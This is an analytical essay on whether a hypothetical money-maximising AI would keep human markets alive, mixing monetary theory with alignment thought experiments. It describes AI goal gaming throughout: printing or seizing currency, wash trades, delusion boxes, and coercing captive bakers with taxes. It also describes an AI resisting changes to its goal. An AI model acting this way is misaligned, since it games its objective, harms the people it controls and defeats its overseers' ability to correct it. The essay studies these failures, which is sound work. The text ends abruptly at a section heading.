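# Could a money-maximising AI keep money meaningful with a captive or sham economy?

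## Why a money-maximiser might keep a small market

A money-maximiser is a hypothetical artificial intelligence whose final goal, pursued for its own sake, is to have as much money as possible. The idea is a variant of the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about a very capable AI that values only the number of paperclips it has. The Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* argues that such an AI would need no malice to destroy humanity. It would need matter and energy to make more paperclips, and because humans and everything they live on consist of matter and energy, it would eventually turn the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories.

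Money looks like a safer goal for an AI than paperclips. Paperclips would still be paperclips if nobody were left to use them, but currency has value because other people accept it in exchange for things. An AI that killed those people would make its own money worthless. It would therefore have a selfish reason to preserve human society, even if nobody had solved the hard problem of making it care about people.

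This argument is better than the more familiar one that a superintelligence would keep humans around to trade with. The familiar argument relies on comparative advantage, the economic result that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, objects that this result assumes both parties continue to exist. Horses can work, but they are sent to the glue factory when their work doesn't cover the cost of their hay. But a money-maximiser also needs people to accept its money, and it is not obvious that a machine could replace them in that role, even if it were better than every human at every job.

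The argument leaves open how many people the AI needs and on what terms it must keep them. If it is enough that somebody accepts the money, a village might work as well as the population of a planet. The villagers might be prisoners, and perhaps they need not be human.

An early version of the dispute appears in the reader comments on Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008). One reader suggested that a utility function (the score an AI acts to raise) measured in dollars "seems fairly unambiguous". Another answered that dollars mean something to humans only as tokens in a "partly consensual" game, and that getting an AI to understand them would be about as hard as getting it to judge human happiness. The post itself describes an AI trained to value smiling faces, which can get smiles only by pleasing people while it is weak but can mass-produce tiny molecular smiley faces once it is powerful.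 A money-maximiser could change in a similar way. At first it has to sell people things they want, but later it can build whatever takes the fewest resources and still counts as a market under its goal. The usual economic models give little help here because, as VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem* puts it, they presume that everyone benefits from taking part in a market, whereas a superintelligent AI could get what it wants by force or persuasion.

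The money-maximiser is a thought experiment, and nobody has shown that any existing AI system has this goal. People do tell AI agents to make money. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, give "Go make $1 million" on a retail platform as an example of the general instructions such agents may take. But that task has a target and a deadline, so an agent can finish it and stop. Hadfield and Koh also warn that training leaves an agent's goals opaque, so its designers cannot be sure what it is optimising. The lack of a known money-maximiser is therefore only mildly reassuring.

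### What money does

Economists usually define money by its functions, and Oner and Asmundson (2018), in *Money*, list three. Money is a medium of exchange, so a mechanic who wants food can sell repairs to anyone and pay a farmer in cash, rather than having to find a farmer whose car has broken down. It is a unit of account, the common measure in which sellers state prices. It is also a store of value, which people can save now and spend later. McLeay, Radia and Thomas (2014) observe in *Money in the modern economy* that Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, does not need money because he eats what he gathers and hunts. An AI alone in the universe with a vault full of cash would be in much the same position.

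A price is the amount of money that buys one unit of something. The textbook chapter *What Is Money?*, from Macmillan, describes a prisoner-of-war camp where cigarettes were the currency. A shirt cost about 80 cigarettes and some prisoners would wash a garment for two, so anyone could work out that a shirt cost as much as having about 40 garments washed. Prices also affect behaviour. When the price of bread rises, some people buy less and some bakers make more.

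Cigarettes are commodity money, since a holder who cannot spend them can still smoke them. Modern currencies are fiat money, which nobody can convert into gold or any other asset on demand. According to the Bank of England's *What is money?*, British banknotes have had no link to gold since 1931. They still carry a promise to pay, but CORE Econ's *The financial sector* points out that a person who hands a £5 note to the Bank of England will receive only another £5 note. Oner and Asmundson attribute the value of fiat money to collective agreement and to taxes, which people must pay in the government's currency and which therefore guarantee some demand for it. The Bank of England estimates that 96% of money in the UK is electronic. A money-maximiser's fortune would most likely be an entry in a ledger, and an AI that controlled the ledger could change that entry to any number.

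Whether that would make it richer depends on the difference between nominal value and purchasing power. Nominal value is an amount counted in currency units, and purchasing power is the goods and services that amount can buy. The two can diverge enormously. McLeay and colleagues give the case of Germany, where prices doubled 38 times in the five years after the First World War. By 1923, something that cost one mark in 1918 cost more than 300 billion marks, so a person with a billion marks could be unable to buy lunch. In 2005, Turkey removed six zeros from its currency, which divided every balance in the country by a million but made nobody poorer. An AI that wanted a large nominal balance would welcome inflation like Germany's and oppose a change like Turkey's, while one that wanted purchasing power would oppose the inflation and be indifferent to the removal of zeros. "As much money as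 possible" could mean either of these, among other things, and the size of market the AI needs depends on the meaning.

### Three kinds of small market

The simplest arrangement is a managed human population. The AI keeps some people alive in a place it controls, and they work, trade and accept its currency. Something like this has existed on a modest scale. Some nineteenth-century firms paid their workers in scrip, private tokens they could spend only at the company's own stores. People in the managed population really do accept the money, in that they hand over goods for it, and the hopeful argument relies on this acceptance. But they need food and space, and the AI has to judge that their acceptance is worth those resources.

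Puppet counterparties would be cheaper than human ones because they don't need to eat. A puppet counterparty is a trading partner that looks independent but takes its orders from the party it trades with. The AI could set up a million customers, each with a name, an account and a purchase history, and have them pay any price it chose. Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) recalls how two bidding algorithms accidentally drove the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. But money today is a kind of IOU, as McLeay and colleagues explain, so one party's money is another party's debt, and if everyone in an economy pooled their assets and debts, the money would cancel out. An AI and its puppets are already pooled. If the AI's account shows a trillion and its puppets owe the trillion, the group as a whole has nothing, though that may not matter to an AI whose goal refers only to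 its own account.

The remaining possibility is trade with other AIs that have aims of their own and buy and sell because they want what the trade brings them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), expects a sufficiently capable AI to stop trading with a human once it can "rearrange your atoms into an even better trading partner", and adds that the replacement might be a drone that asks for no payment at all. Such a drone would not suit a money-maximiser, which needs partners that ask for payment. Alexander's essay describes what an economy of such partners might look like. One company turns steel into mining robots, another uses mining robots to get steel, and each sells to the other indefinitely without any human wanting either product. He thought such loops unlikely to form except by accident, because companies arise to serve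 human customers and no human has a reason to finance a loop that serves nobody. A money-maximiser, however, would have a reason to finance one.

It is less clear that AI agents would care about the money. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) placed language-model agents in groups of six and gave them paid tasks and a balance of "energy". An agent that ran out of energy dropped out of the simulation. The agents could transfer energy to one another, and they made gifts and loans without being told to. In four simulations, the agents could still see and transfer their balances, but the balances no longer affected what they could do. They made 1 transfer in these simulations, compared with 41 in the four matched simulations where energy counted. They still competed for access to the tasks, so they had not lost interest in everything. Four short simulations cannot settle how more capable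 agents would behave, but the result suggests that AI agents are no more willing than people to exchange a token that does nothing, and that a money-maximiser with AI partners would have to make its currency matter to them.

### A settlement of 100 bakers

Suppose the AI chooses people and keeps 100 adults in a settlement. Each can bake 3 loaves of bread a day and needs 2 to live, so the settlement can produce 100 spare loaves a day. The AI controls the currency and holds one trillion tokens.

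At one token a loaf, the AI has enough money for a trillion loaves, but far fewer exist. If it bought the whole surplus of 100 loaves every day at that price, it would take ten billion days, or about 27 million years, to spend its money. If it offered everything it had for a single day's surplus, the price would rise to ten billion tokens a loaf, and it would still get only 100 loaves. Giving itself a second trillion tokens would double that price without adding any bread. It could seize all 300 loaves on one day, but if it kept doing so it would soon have no bakers.

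The AI's nominal balance can grow without limit, but it can never buy more than 100 loaves a day. These numbers don't determine how well the bakers live. The spare loaves could go to them or to the AI, and a baker living on two loaves may accept tokens as readily as one living on three, or more readily. The AI would also have to give the bakers a reason to want tokens, for example by demanding a tax in them.

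### Captive and hollowed-out economies

Such a settlement can go wrong in two ways, separately or together. In a captive economy, participants cannot leave, and one party controls the currency, the jobs and the goods. In a hollowed-out economy, prices, trades and balances still exist but no longer guide who gets what.

The prisoner-of-war camp had a nearly captive economy, although its currency, cigarettes, was the prisoners' own and not the guards'. The money kept its full meaning. Even non-smokers accepted cigarettes, because having more of them let a prisoner get more of what he wanted, and a shirt went to someone willing to pay 80 for it.

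Now suppose the AI delivers two loaves to every baker's door each morning and takes away the rest of the bread. In the afternoon, the bakers pay one another tokens, at a posted price, for bread they have already eaten. The AI can raise the price from 1 token to 50 without changing what anyone eats. This settlement is both captive and hollowed out. If the AI opened the gates but kept up the deliveries, the settlement would still be hollowed out but no longer captive.

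A market can be partly hollow. Hadfield and Koh consider ordinary open markets in which AI agents shop for people and slightly misjudge what they want. If the agents all err in the same direction, prices can drift away from what people want. Those prices still direct goods to buyers, but they carry less information about human wants.

A controlling AI would probably find the hollow version easier to run. McLeay and colleagues cite research arguing that money exists because people cannot fully trust one another's promises and nobody keeps a record of every transaction. An AI that watched every trade and enforced every debt would remove both reasons. An opinion column in Arab News, *Will artificial intelligence kill off money?*, argues that people need money because they live in a market economy and "not a preprogrammed world", and that they hold it as protection against uncertainty. The more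 completely the AI plans the settlement, the less useful tokens become. To keep them useful, it would have to let the bakers make some decisions, such as who bakes more and who eats the third loaf, and accept their choices.

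## What "more money" could mean, and the smallest market each meaning needs

The AI that runs the settlement of 100 bakers has a trillion tokens. Whether that makes it rich depends on what its designers told it to count. They might have meant the number of tokens it holds, their value at the latest price, the goods the whole hoard would actually buy, or the amount of work free people would willingly do for it.

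In ordinary life, all four measures rise together. A shopkeeper who earns another $100 has more dollars, can value them at more bread, could actually buy that bread, and could pay somebody to mend the roof. So an AI could not learn from a record of ordinary earning and spending which measure its designers had in mind. *Magical Categories* makes the same point about the AI trained on smiles. It can count a molecular smiley face as a smile or refuse to, and either choice fits every example it has seen. An AI that controls a currency would face much the same ambiguity, because it could greatly increase one measure of its wealth without increasing the others.

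The readers who argued about money under that post in 2008 discovered this by trial and error. One had called a goal measured in dollars "fairly unambiguous", but kept revising it as others pointed out how an AI could satisfy it. The goal was first defined in dollars, then in their value in gold or oil, and finally in what an owner could actually get.

### The number of units

On the simplest reading, the AI's score is nominal value, the number M of currency units it holds.

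The first objection in the thread was "Oy vey" and a link to an article on hyperinflation. The defender answered that the goal could be wealth instead of money, and that anyone who doesn't trust their country's currency can measure their wealth by converting it to gold, silver or barrels of oil. The defender also argued that wealth, unlike happiness, is "easy to measure, and difficult to counterfeit".

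A critic then pointed out that an AI that wanted wealth in US dollars could do "astronomically better" by taking control of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, than through any kind of business. If its designers had defined a dollar as something the Federal Reserve issues, the AI would keep only as much of the Federal Reserve as that definition required and have it issue 3^^^3 bills. That number is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, in a tower more than seven trillion levels high. The universe doesn't contain enough atoms to print that many bills, but an AI that accepted electronic dollars wouldn't need to print them.

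This reading therefore needs no market. The AI needs an account and an issuer that meets the definition. A clumsy definition might accidentally require a few people. For example, if it mentioned the Federal Reserve's board of governors, the AI might keep seven people alive to sit on it, but they would not have to buy or sell anything.

An AI with this goal might not even leave everyone else alone. A computer can store a balance of one trillion in 40 binary digits, and each further digit doubles the largest balance it can store, so more memory means more money. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy warns in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014) that a reward-seeking machine might convert all the matter in the universe into memory to store an ever larger number. If that number is a bank balance, the money-maximiser, like a paperclip maximiser, could use the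 matter that people are made of.

### The latest price times the quantity

Marked value takes some account of what money can buy. The usual way to calculate it is to multiply the quantity of an asset by its latest price. Here the asset is money, so its price is the amount of bread that one token last bought. If p is the latest price of a loaf in tokens, then

marked value in loaves = M ÷ p.

In the last trade, one token bought one loaf, so at that price the AI's trillion tokens are worth a trillion loaves. The settlement bakes 300 loaves a day and would need about nine million years to bake that many, even if nobody ate any of them.

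Accountants measure wealth this way every day. IFRS Community's *Fair Value Framework (IFRS 13)* explains the international rule for a large holding of identical assets, such as shares, that trade in an active market. The owner values the holding at price times quantity, even if selling all of it at once might move the price. The IFRS Foundation's standard itself describes the aim as estimating the price in an orderly sale. Anybody can check the result, and the error is tiny for an investor with a thousand shares in a big company, but it is enormous for an owner who holds most of the supply.

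The critic's next example relied on this gap. Suppose the AI's goal is wealth that it can convert to barrels of oil. It could set up an oil bank and issue itself far more one-barrel vouchers than the bank's reserves could cover. The defender replied that nobody in the marketplace would redeem such vouchers, so they would be worthless, and that everyone would realise this, "including the AI".

The critic answered that the bank stands ready to exchange any particular voucher for a barrel. Suppose it has 1,000 barrels and has issued a trillion vouchers. If the AI's goal is defined by looking up the value of each voucher and adding them up, the total is a trillion barrels. The bank would run out after 1,000 exchanges, but the AI holds all the vouchers and has no reason to cash them. The critic compared this to Fort Knox, where the US government stores gold. People often value that gold at the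 market price per ounce times the number of ounces, although selling all of it would send the price "into a nosedive".

The defender has a point about open markets. If independent traders found out how many vouchers existed, they would pay less for each one, and the marked value of the hoard would collapse. But this gives the AI a reason to get rid of independent traders, or at least to keep them ignorant. If the AI values its hoard at the last sale price, a locked settlement where one baker sells one loaf is much safer for it than a market where thousands of people can see the accounts and bid against one another.

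If "more money" means a hoard worth more at the latest price, the AI needs only one sale, or one a day if its designers required a fresh daily price. The AI can also choose the terms. Suppose it holds a trillion tokens and a loaf of bread costs one token. If it persuades a well-fed baker to sell a loaf for a millionth of a token, the hoard's value at the latest price rises from a trillion loaves to a million trillion. It could reward the baker with a better bed, which wouldn't appear in the price. It may not even need the baker, since a wash trade, in which the same party is in effect both buyer and seller, also produces a latest price.

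Valuing the money against many goods instead of one makes this harder, but the critic pointed out that some goods, such as new paintings by Van Gogh, are no longer available. If the basket includes something that has stopped trading, the designers have to decide what price to give it. The critic thought that any precise definition of wealth would involve huge numbers of such decisions, each depending on what people value.

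### Would the AI think it was cheating?

The defender also argued that a clever AI would not want to fool itself, and that the critic had fallen for a "wirehead fallacy".

The word wirehead comes from experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner did on rats in the 1950s. As Yampolskiy describes them, the researchers put an electrode into the reward area of each rat's brain and gave the rat a lever that switched on the current. The rats pressed the lever without rest, lost interest in food, water and sex, and crossed an electrified grid to reach it. A machine wireheads when it triggers its reward directly, without doing the work that was supposed to earn it.

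Yampolskiy calls the result counterfeit utility. His list of human examples, which draws on the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, begins with counterfeit currency. Money is supposed to measure the value of goods and services, but a counterfeiter makes money without providing any. Students who hack into a school computer to change their grades do something similar. So did a rule in Eurisko, a program from the late 1970s that scored its own rules by how often they contributed to good results. The rule got a very high score just by finding highly rated rules and adding itself to the list of rules credited with proposing them.

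*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their measurement of utility from this kind of corruption. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) explains why, using the example of a chess robot that keeps a register of how many games it has won. A robot whose goal is to make the register as big as possible can stop playing chess and simply increase the number, but one whose goal is to win games has no reason to do this, because changing the register wins no games. The defender of the money goal relied on this argument, reasoning that an AI that wanted real wealth would recognise that unbacked vouchers were not real wealth and would not print them.

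The critic accepted that an AI would guard against counterfeit utility, but said the AI would judge what was counterfeit by its current goal. The critic added, "If the utility function isn't what you wanted, this doesn't help." An AI that takes over the Federal Reserve and issues itself dollars has not tampered with its reward, because it was told to get dollars and the dollars it got are genuine, which it can check.

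This seems right, and the problem is worse for money than for chess. A chess game is separate from the record of it, so somebody who changes the record clearly hasn't won. But with an electronic currency, the record is the money, so an AI that increases its balance in a ledger it controls has made money in the same sense that a central bank does. Whether that is cheating depends on what the AI's designers wanted the money for, which they may not have told it.

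If an AI protects its goal from modification, as Omohundro argues, it will protect a bad version of that goal too. An AI that counted units of money would resist any attempt to make it care instead about the bread that money buys.

Yampolskiy is less confident than Omohundro that advanced machines will avoid wireheading. He considers it an unsolved problem for self-improving systems above a certain level of ability, and notes that a machine might swap its goal for an easier one. He also cites theoretical work from 2011 by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau on a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent control what its own senses report. They concluded that a reinforcement learning agent, which tries to collect as much reward as possible, would use the box because the reward is part of what it observes. If somebody trained a money-maximiser by rewarding it for the balance it saw on a screen,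 it could do without both the bakers and the ledger and just show itself a large number.

### What the hoard would really buy

The defender's last version of the goal was more robust. The AI should maximise "actual access to the real world resources", not the value of some internal register. The defender thought the number of grams of gold the AI could buy would work "pretty well" as a measure. A more careful designer could use a mixture of chemical elements, space and energy, in proportion to expected needs. The exact proportions would hardly matter, because someone who was still a billionaire wouldn't mind having slightly more gold than they could use.

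A person might not mind, but a maximiser keeps going past a billion. "The number of grams of gold you could buy" is also still ambiguous. It could mean the AI's money divided by today's gold price, which is marked value again, or the amount of gold the AI would get if it spent all its money.

The realisable value is the gold an owner would actually receive by selling. The finance paper *A proposal for impact-adjusted valuation* (2012) explains why it differs from marked value. A market price is a marginal price, meaning the price a very small sale would fetch, and a large sale pushes it down. The paper proposes that investors value their holdings at what they could expect to get by selling them, based on research into how far sales move prices. This matters most for investors who have borrowed to buy, because they could see before buying that they would be borrowing too much, rather than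 finding out after the damage is done, as they do with the usual method.

The bakers can show how this works for money. Suppose that each morning they are keen to have a few tokens and will give almost a whole loaf for the first one. As they collect more tokens and have less bread left to spare, they offer less. The 100th token of the day gets the AI half a loaf and the 200th gets it nothing. In other words, when the AI has already spent x tokens that day, the next one buys

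1 − x/200 loaves.

This is a straight, downward-sloping demand curve for tokens. The total number of loaves the AI gets for x tokens is x times the average rate, which is halfway between the first rate and the last. That gives x − x²/400 loaves, for x up to 200.

| Tokens spent in one day | Marked value, in loaves | Loaves the AI really gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | just under 1 |
| 50 | 50 | about 44 |
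| 100 | 100 | 75 |
| 200 | 200 | 100 |
| 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 100 |

For a single token the two values are almost the same. For the whole hoard, marked value is ten billion times too high.

Realisable value also depends on how long the AI is willing to wait. It can get at most 100 loaves in a day, 36,500 in a year and about 3.7 million in a century. With the demand curve, the AI pays 200 tokens for each day's 100 loaves, so its money buys half as much bread as it would at one token a loaf and lasts about half as long as the 27 million years it would last at that price. Even this is generous, because it assumes that the bakers want tokens as much each day as they did the day before. In reality, they would accumulate tokens, and the AI would have to find a way to make them want more.

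An AI that wanted realisable value would therefore have little reason to print money. It would gain much more from another 100 bakers, who would double the daily surplus, or from better ovens. This is the first reading where the AI gains from having productive people, and where their number matters.

Under this definition, the smallest market that gives the AI any score is one seller who has something to spare and a reason to take the token. A maximiser would want a larger market, but the sellers would not need to be free to leave. The locked settlement produces the same surplus whether or not the bakers want to go. The definition also doesn't require human sellers. A machine that bakes as much as a person leaves a larger surplus because it eats none of the bread, so the AI has a good reason to replace the bakers if it may count purchases from machines.

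### Work that free people would do for it

Another reader in the 2008 thread thought that no measure of wealth would work. If you measure wealth in dollars, you get hyperinflation. If you measure it in resources, the AI cuts down all the trees for lumber and turns all the animals into oil, even if new technology means nobody needs either. If you find the right value for every resource, and have the AI turn the resources into products and hand them out, one of the products will cause cancer, because nobody told the AI that people don't want cancer. The reader concluded that the AI would have to understand what people want as well as they do. But you could ask an AI that understood this to do what people want, and the money would be unnecessary.

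One way to bring human wants into the goal without listing them is to let people decide for themselves whether the money is worth having. On this reading, the AI's wealth is its command over the willing labour of free people. Say that a person is free if they can turn the AI down and still live at or above some standard, b. The AI's score is then

W = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ,

where n is the number of free people and each h is the number of hours that one of them would choose to work in a day for the AI's money.

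The locked settlement scores zero, however hard the bakers work, because none of them can refuse. Suppose the AI opens the gates, and a baker can make a decent living on the land outside. Forty bakers leave and want nothing more to do with the AI. The other sixty stay, each willing to work five hours a day for tokens, so the AI scores 300 hours a day. More tokens might tempt them to work longer, but sixty people cannot supply more than 1,440 hours a day.

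The smallest market with any score is one free person and the things that make that person free, including food and land that the AI does not control. The tokens must also buy something worth having, since a free person will not work for tokens that buy nothing. Because the score adds up over people, the AI would aim for a large population of free people. Of the four readings, this is the closest to the meaning intended in the hopeful argument about money, and the only one that a captive economy fails by definition.

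But the definition is less generous than it sounds, because the AI would want everybody's alternative to working for it to be as poor as the definition allows. A baker who can fall back on two loaves a day may work all day for a third, but if he could fall back on five, he would have little reason to work for a sixth. If b is two loaves a day, the AI would make sure that people who refused to work for it got exactly two. People would then count as free, and most would work for the AI.

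The AI could also change what people are willing to do. Yampolskiy lists changing human desires, or even human bodies, among the ways a machine might raise its reward. A money-maximiser might raise people to love earning tokens above all else, and they would work long hours without any threat. Most of us would hesitate to call them free. But to exclude this case, the designers would have to say which influences on a person's wishes are acceptable, and that is no easier than saying what counts as a real smile.

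W is also hard to measure, which is a reason to doubt that a money-maximiser would have this goal. A program can look up a balance or the latest price. To calculate W, it would have to know what each person would do if they refused the AI's offer, and how well they would live afterwards, which no ledger records. Designers who want a goal that is "easy to measure" are therefore likely to choose the number of units or the marked value, and neither requires the AI to keep anybody alive as a customer.

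## Taxes, debts and rations: making captives accept a currency

An AI that wants its money to buy things, and not just to count units, needs people who will give up bread or work in exchange for its money. The bakers in the settlement have no natural reason to do this, because they can't eat tokens, and the more tokens they have saved, the less they want another. The AI can deal with both problems by making the bakers owe it tokens.

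### How to make people want a worthless token

Warren Mosler is a central figure in Modern Monetary Theory, a school of economics that traces a currency's value to the taxes people have to pay in it. In *The 7 Deadly Innocent Frauds of Economic Policy*, he explains the idea with a family. The parents make coupons and pay them to their children for doing chores. The children have no use for coupons, so the parents demand 10 a week and punish them if they don't pay. The children now want coupons and will do chores to get them.

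In talks, Mosler tells a harsher version with his own business cards. Strether (2017) transcribes it in *Taxes, and the Parable of "Turning Litter Into Money"*. Mosler offers the cards to the audience in return for tidying the room. Heteconomist's *MMT in Simple Parables* explains that people see little reason to accept until they learn that they need a card to get out and that his friend at the door has a gun.

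The AI could do the same to the bakers in three steps. First, it announces that every adult owes it five tokens by the end of the month, and that it won't accept bread or anything else instead. Second, it offers one token for each day's work. It must do this before collecting any tax, because the bakers have no tokens until it pays them. New Economic Perspectives' *How Fiat Money Works* (2014) makes the same point about the parents, who must spend coupons before they can collect them. Third, the AI punishes anyone who doesn't pay in full. The bakers will spend their tokens on the tax, so they will need more next month.

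The AI doesn't need to tax everybody. Wray (2014), in *From the State Theory of Money to Modern Money Theory*, quotes the economist Abba Lerner, who wrote in 1947 that if a state will accept its money for taxes, "the trick is done". People who owe taxes will accept the money, and other people will accept it because they know the taxpayers will. A baker who owes nothing can sell a loaf for a token and later spend it with a neighbour who owes tax.

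Loans work in a similar way. Wray cites Hyman Minsky, who argued that bank deposits have value partly because the many people who owe money to banks will work or sell things to get the deposits they need to repay it. The AI could lend each baker a sack of flour and demand repayment in tokens. It could also fine people. A. Mitchell Innes, writing in 1913 and 1914, thought that money began with wergild, tribal fines that wrongdoers paid to their victims to prevent blood feuds.

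### The case that taxes drive money

The German economist Georg Friedrich Knapp developed this view into a theory in 1905. He compared money to the tin disc that a theatre cloakroom gives people for their coats. The disc is valuable because the cloakroom will accept it, whatever it is made of. Knapp thought a state's money is likewise whatever the state accepts at its own pay offices. He had less faith in legal tender laws, which tell people to accept a currency from one another, and said they merely "express a pious hope".

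If Knapp was right, the AI could create a market as well as a currency. Wray extends the theory to any authority that can impose an obligation, and argues that such an authority doesn't need an existing market. Suppose the AI wants to buy only firewood, and some of the bakers can't chop wood. They still owe the tax, so they would have to bake something for the woodcutters in exchange for tokens, even if neither group had ever traded before.

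The AI could also print tokens quite freely. *The Tax-Foundation Theory of Fiat Money* (2009) models a government that accepts only its own currency for taxes. A stable government can often keep that currency in circulation even while it issues more and each unit loses value.

Farmer (2025), in *Modern Monetary Theory*, calls Mosler's household analogy "profoundly misleading" because people are born and die, so a government that borrows or prints too much leaves the cost to later generations. This objection applies to Mosler's conclusions about government debt, not to the claim that children will do chores for coupons if they would otherwise be punished.

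### Hut taxes in colonial Africa

Colonial governments in Africa tried something very like the parable. They imposed hut taxes and poll taxes (a fixed sum per person) and demanded payment in colonial currency. People who grew their own food had little reason to work for Europeans until they needed that currency to pay the taxes. Forstater (2005), in *Taxation and Primitive Accumulation*, documents how governments used these taxes to push Africans into working for wages or growing crops for sale, with examples from many colonies, including Nigeria, German East Africa, Southern Rhodesia and South Africa.

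In Real Progressives' *MMT, Models, Multidisciplinarity*, an economist recalls at first thinking Mosler's argument "the most implausible idea", but taking it seriously after reading Forstater's historical evidence that taxes had made people use a currency that was otherwise useless to them. The article adds that taxes are compulsory in both democracies and authoritarian states.

The evidence shows that a ruler can create demand for a currency among people who were getting by without it. It is less clear how much of that demand came from the tax alone. Forstater notes that colonisers also seized land and used forced labour, and a farmer who has lost his land needs wages whether or not he owes tax. People could also use the currency to buy imported goods, and Forstater (2023) examines how the taxes encouraged them to consume European products. Governments also wanted the revenue, and where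 almost no land was registered, it was easier to count huts than to tax harvests.

An AI that ran a settlement could combine all these methods, because it would control the land, jobs, imports and taxes.

### Money that nobody imposes

The older rival theory is that money arises because people find it useful. In *On the Origins of Money* (1892), Menger starts from the fact that some goods are much easier to sell than others. A man who brings astronomical instruments to market and wants bread would do better to swap them first for something more people want, such as cattle or salt, even if he already has enough of it. Other traders notice that this works and copy him. As the habit spreads, the good that is easiest to sell becomes even easier to sell, until everybody accepts it.

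Menger concluded that money originated as "a social, and not a state institution". He accepted that a legislature could create money and that states had improved it by minting reliable coins, but he denied that money usually began through legislation.

Menger's traders start with goods that people want for their own sake. In *On Money as a Medium of Exchange*, Kiyotaki and Wright (1989) showed that an intrinsically useless token can circulate too. In their model, people specialise in producing different goods, meet at random and trade in pairs. Which goods become money depends partly on their physical properties and partly on what people believe others will accept. In some equilibria (outcomes where nobody gains by changing their own behaviour), everyone accepts a fiat currency because they expect everyone else to. Neither the model nor the cigarette trade among prisoners of war needed a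 tax to get people to accept the currency.

These theories conflict over how money began, but the AI can use either. A tax can be enough to make people accept a currency even if it isn't necessary. It is especially useful to a controller because it works regardless of what the bakers expect one another to do. Davis, Korenok and colleagues point out in *Playing with Money* (2019) that any reasonable model of fiat money also has an equilibrium where the money is worthless. If each baker expects the others to refuse tokens, each is right to refuse them. But a baker who owes five tokens on the 30th will want five tokens even if he thinks his neighbours are wrong to accept them.

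### When everybody knows the money will end

The difference matters most if the currency has an end date. Suppose there is no tax, and the AI announces that it will abolish the token after day 30. On day 30, nobody will give up a loaf for a token, because they can't spend it later. The bakers know this on day 29, so they refuse tokens then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so the token is worthless from day 1.

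Economists call this reasoning backward induction. Uneasy Money's *The Paradox of Fiat Money* (2011) applies it to the end of the world. At some point nobody will be left to accept money, and if people can foresee this, money should have no value now.

A tax due on day 30 stops the unravelling. On day 29, anyone short of tokens will give up bread for one, so tokens are worth accepting on day 28 and every earlier day. In *Fiat Exchange in Finite Economies*, Kovenock and de Vries (2002) call this kind of solution a boundary condition and trace it to Adam Smith, who suggested in 1776 that a prince could give paper money value by demanding it for some of his taxes. A penalty for bankruptcy can have the same effect.

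In the last month, however, the AI has to be careful about how many tokens the bakers hold. If the 100 bakers owe 500 tokens between them and hold 600, they will be left with 100 that nobody needs. Holders of spare tokens will compete to get rid of them, and the price will fall towards zero. If the bakers hold only 450, those who are short will bid the price up.

Another way to make an expiring currency acceptable is to replace it with a new one. *Renovatio Monetae* (Svensson and Westermark, 2020) describes a practice that lasted almost 200 years in large parts of medieval Europe. Coins were legal for only a limited time, and then people had to exchange them for new ones at a rate they knew in advance. This amounted to a tax on holding money. An AI whose bakers had saved too many tokens could offer them three new tokens for every four old ones, and the bakers would have to earn the difference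 again.

Uncertainty about when trading will end can keep a currency in use even without a tax or an exchange. Uneasy Money's *Further Thoughts on Bitcoins, Fiat Moneys, and Network Effects* (2017) concedes that backward induction works only if people know the end date for certain. Kovenock and de Vries show that people can accept money in an economy that definitely ends, as long as they don't know how close they are to the end of the chain of trades.

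In their simplest model, three people form a ring. Each can make something that the previous person wants, and one of them, picked at random, receives a single token. Whoever gets it first can spend it, but will refuse to take it back at the end, since by then it is useless. A person who is offered the token knows that they weren't first, but not whether they are second or third. If they are second, they can pass the token on and get the full benefit of trade, m. If they are third, they have worked for nothing and get only k, which is less than the a they would have had by refusing to trade. The chances are equal, so accepting is worthwhile if

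(m + k) ÷ 2 ≥ a.

If m is 4, k is 1 and a is 2, the average of m and k is 2.5, which is more than a, so they should accept. In a ring of 100 people, the chance of getting stuck with the token is 1 in 99, so even a small gain from trade is usually enough to make accepting worthwhile. If an AI let everybody see the full record of trades, the last person would know to refuse the token, and the arrangement would fail.

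Real people may not need the uncertainty. Davis and colleagues had volunteers play a trading game in which everyone knew their place in the line and when the game would end. Trade soon died out without a token, but there was a good deal of it with a worthless token, although backward induction implies there should have been none. The token increased trade more in this game than in two others designed to make accepting it rational. This puzzled the researchers, because players who were just generous, or bad at reasoning backwards, should have traded without the token too. The sessions were short, so we can't tell from them whether bakers would keep accepting a doomed token after watching several currencies expire.

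### How much work a tax can extract

A tax can make people want tokens, but it can't give them more time to work. A baker who needs 20 days to bake the 60 loaves they live on has 10 days left in a 30-day month.

Suppose the tax is five tokens and the AI pays one token for a day's work. Out of 30 days, each baker works five for the AI, spends 20 baking their own food and has five to spare. If the AI halves the pay, each baker has to work 10 days to cover the tax and has none to spare. Paying people less has doubled the value of the AI's currency, because each token now buys two days of work instead of one.

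The AI can't do this again. At a third of a token a day, the tax takes 15 days to earn, which leaves the baker time to make only 45 of the 60 loaves. The AI must then either feed people or let them starve. If the work it buys is also baking, it can feed them with the bread they baked for it, as this table shows for each adult.

| Pay for a day's work, in tokens | Days worked for the tax | Loaves the baker is short | Loaves the AI can keep |
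|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| 1/2 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| 1/3 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 1/4 | 20 | 30 | 30 |

At a wage below half a token a day, the AI gets more work but has to return the extra bread. It never keeps more than 30 loaves per adult a month, or 3,000 for 100 adults, which is the same 100 a day that the settlement could always spare. In practice the limit would be lower, because a baker who spends 10 days on the tax and 20 on food will go hungry or miss the payment after one day of illness.

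With a tax of T tokens a month, a token can be worth at most 10 ÷ T days of work before the bakers need feeding, or two days if the tax is five tokens. But the AI chooses T. If it cuts the tax to a thousandth of a token and pays a ten-thousandth of a token a day, the bakers still work 10 days, but a whole token is now worth 10,000 days at the going rate. The AI gets no more bread from this change, but if it measures its wealth by multiplying its trillion tokens by the latest price, that figure becomes 5,000 times larger.

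### Food for tokens only

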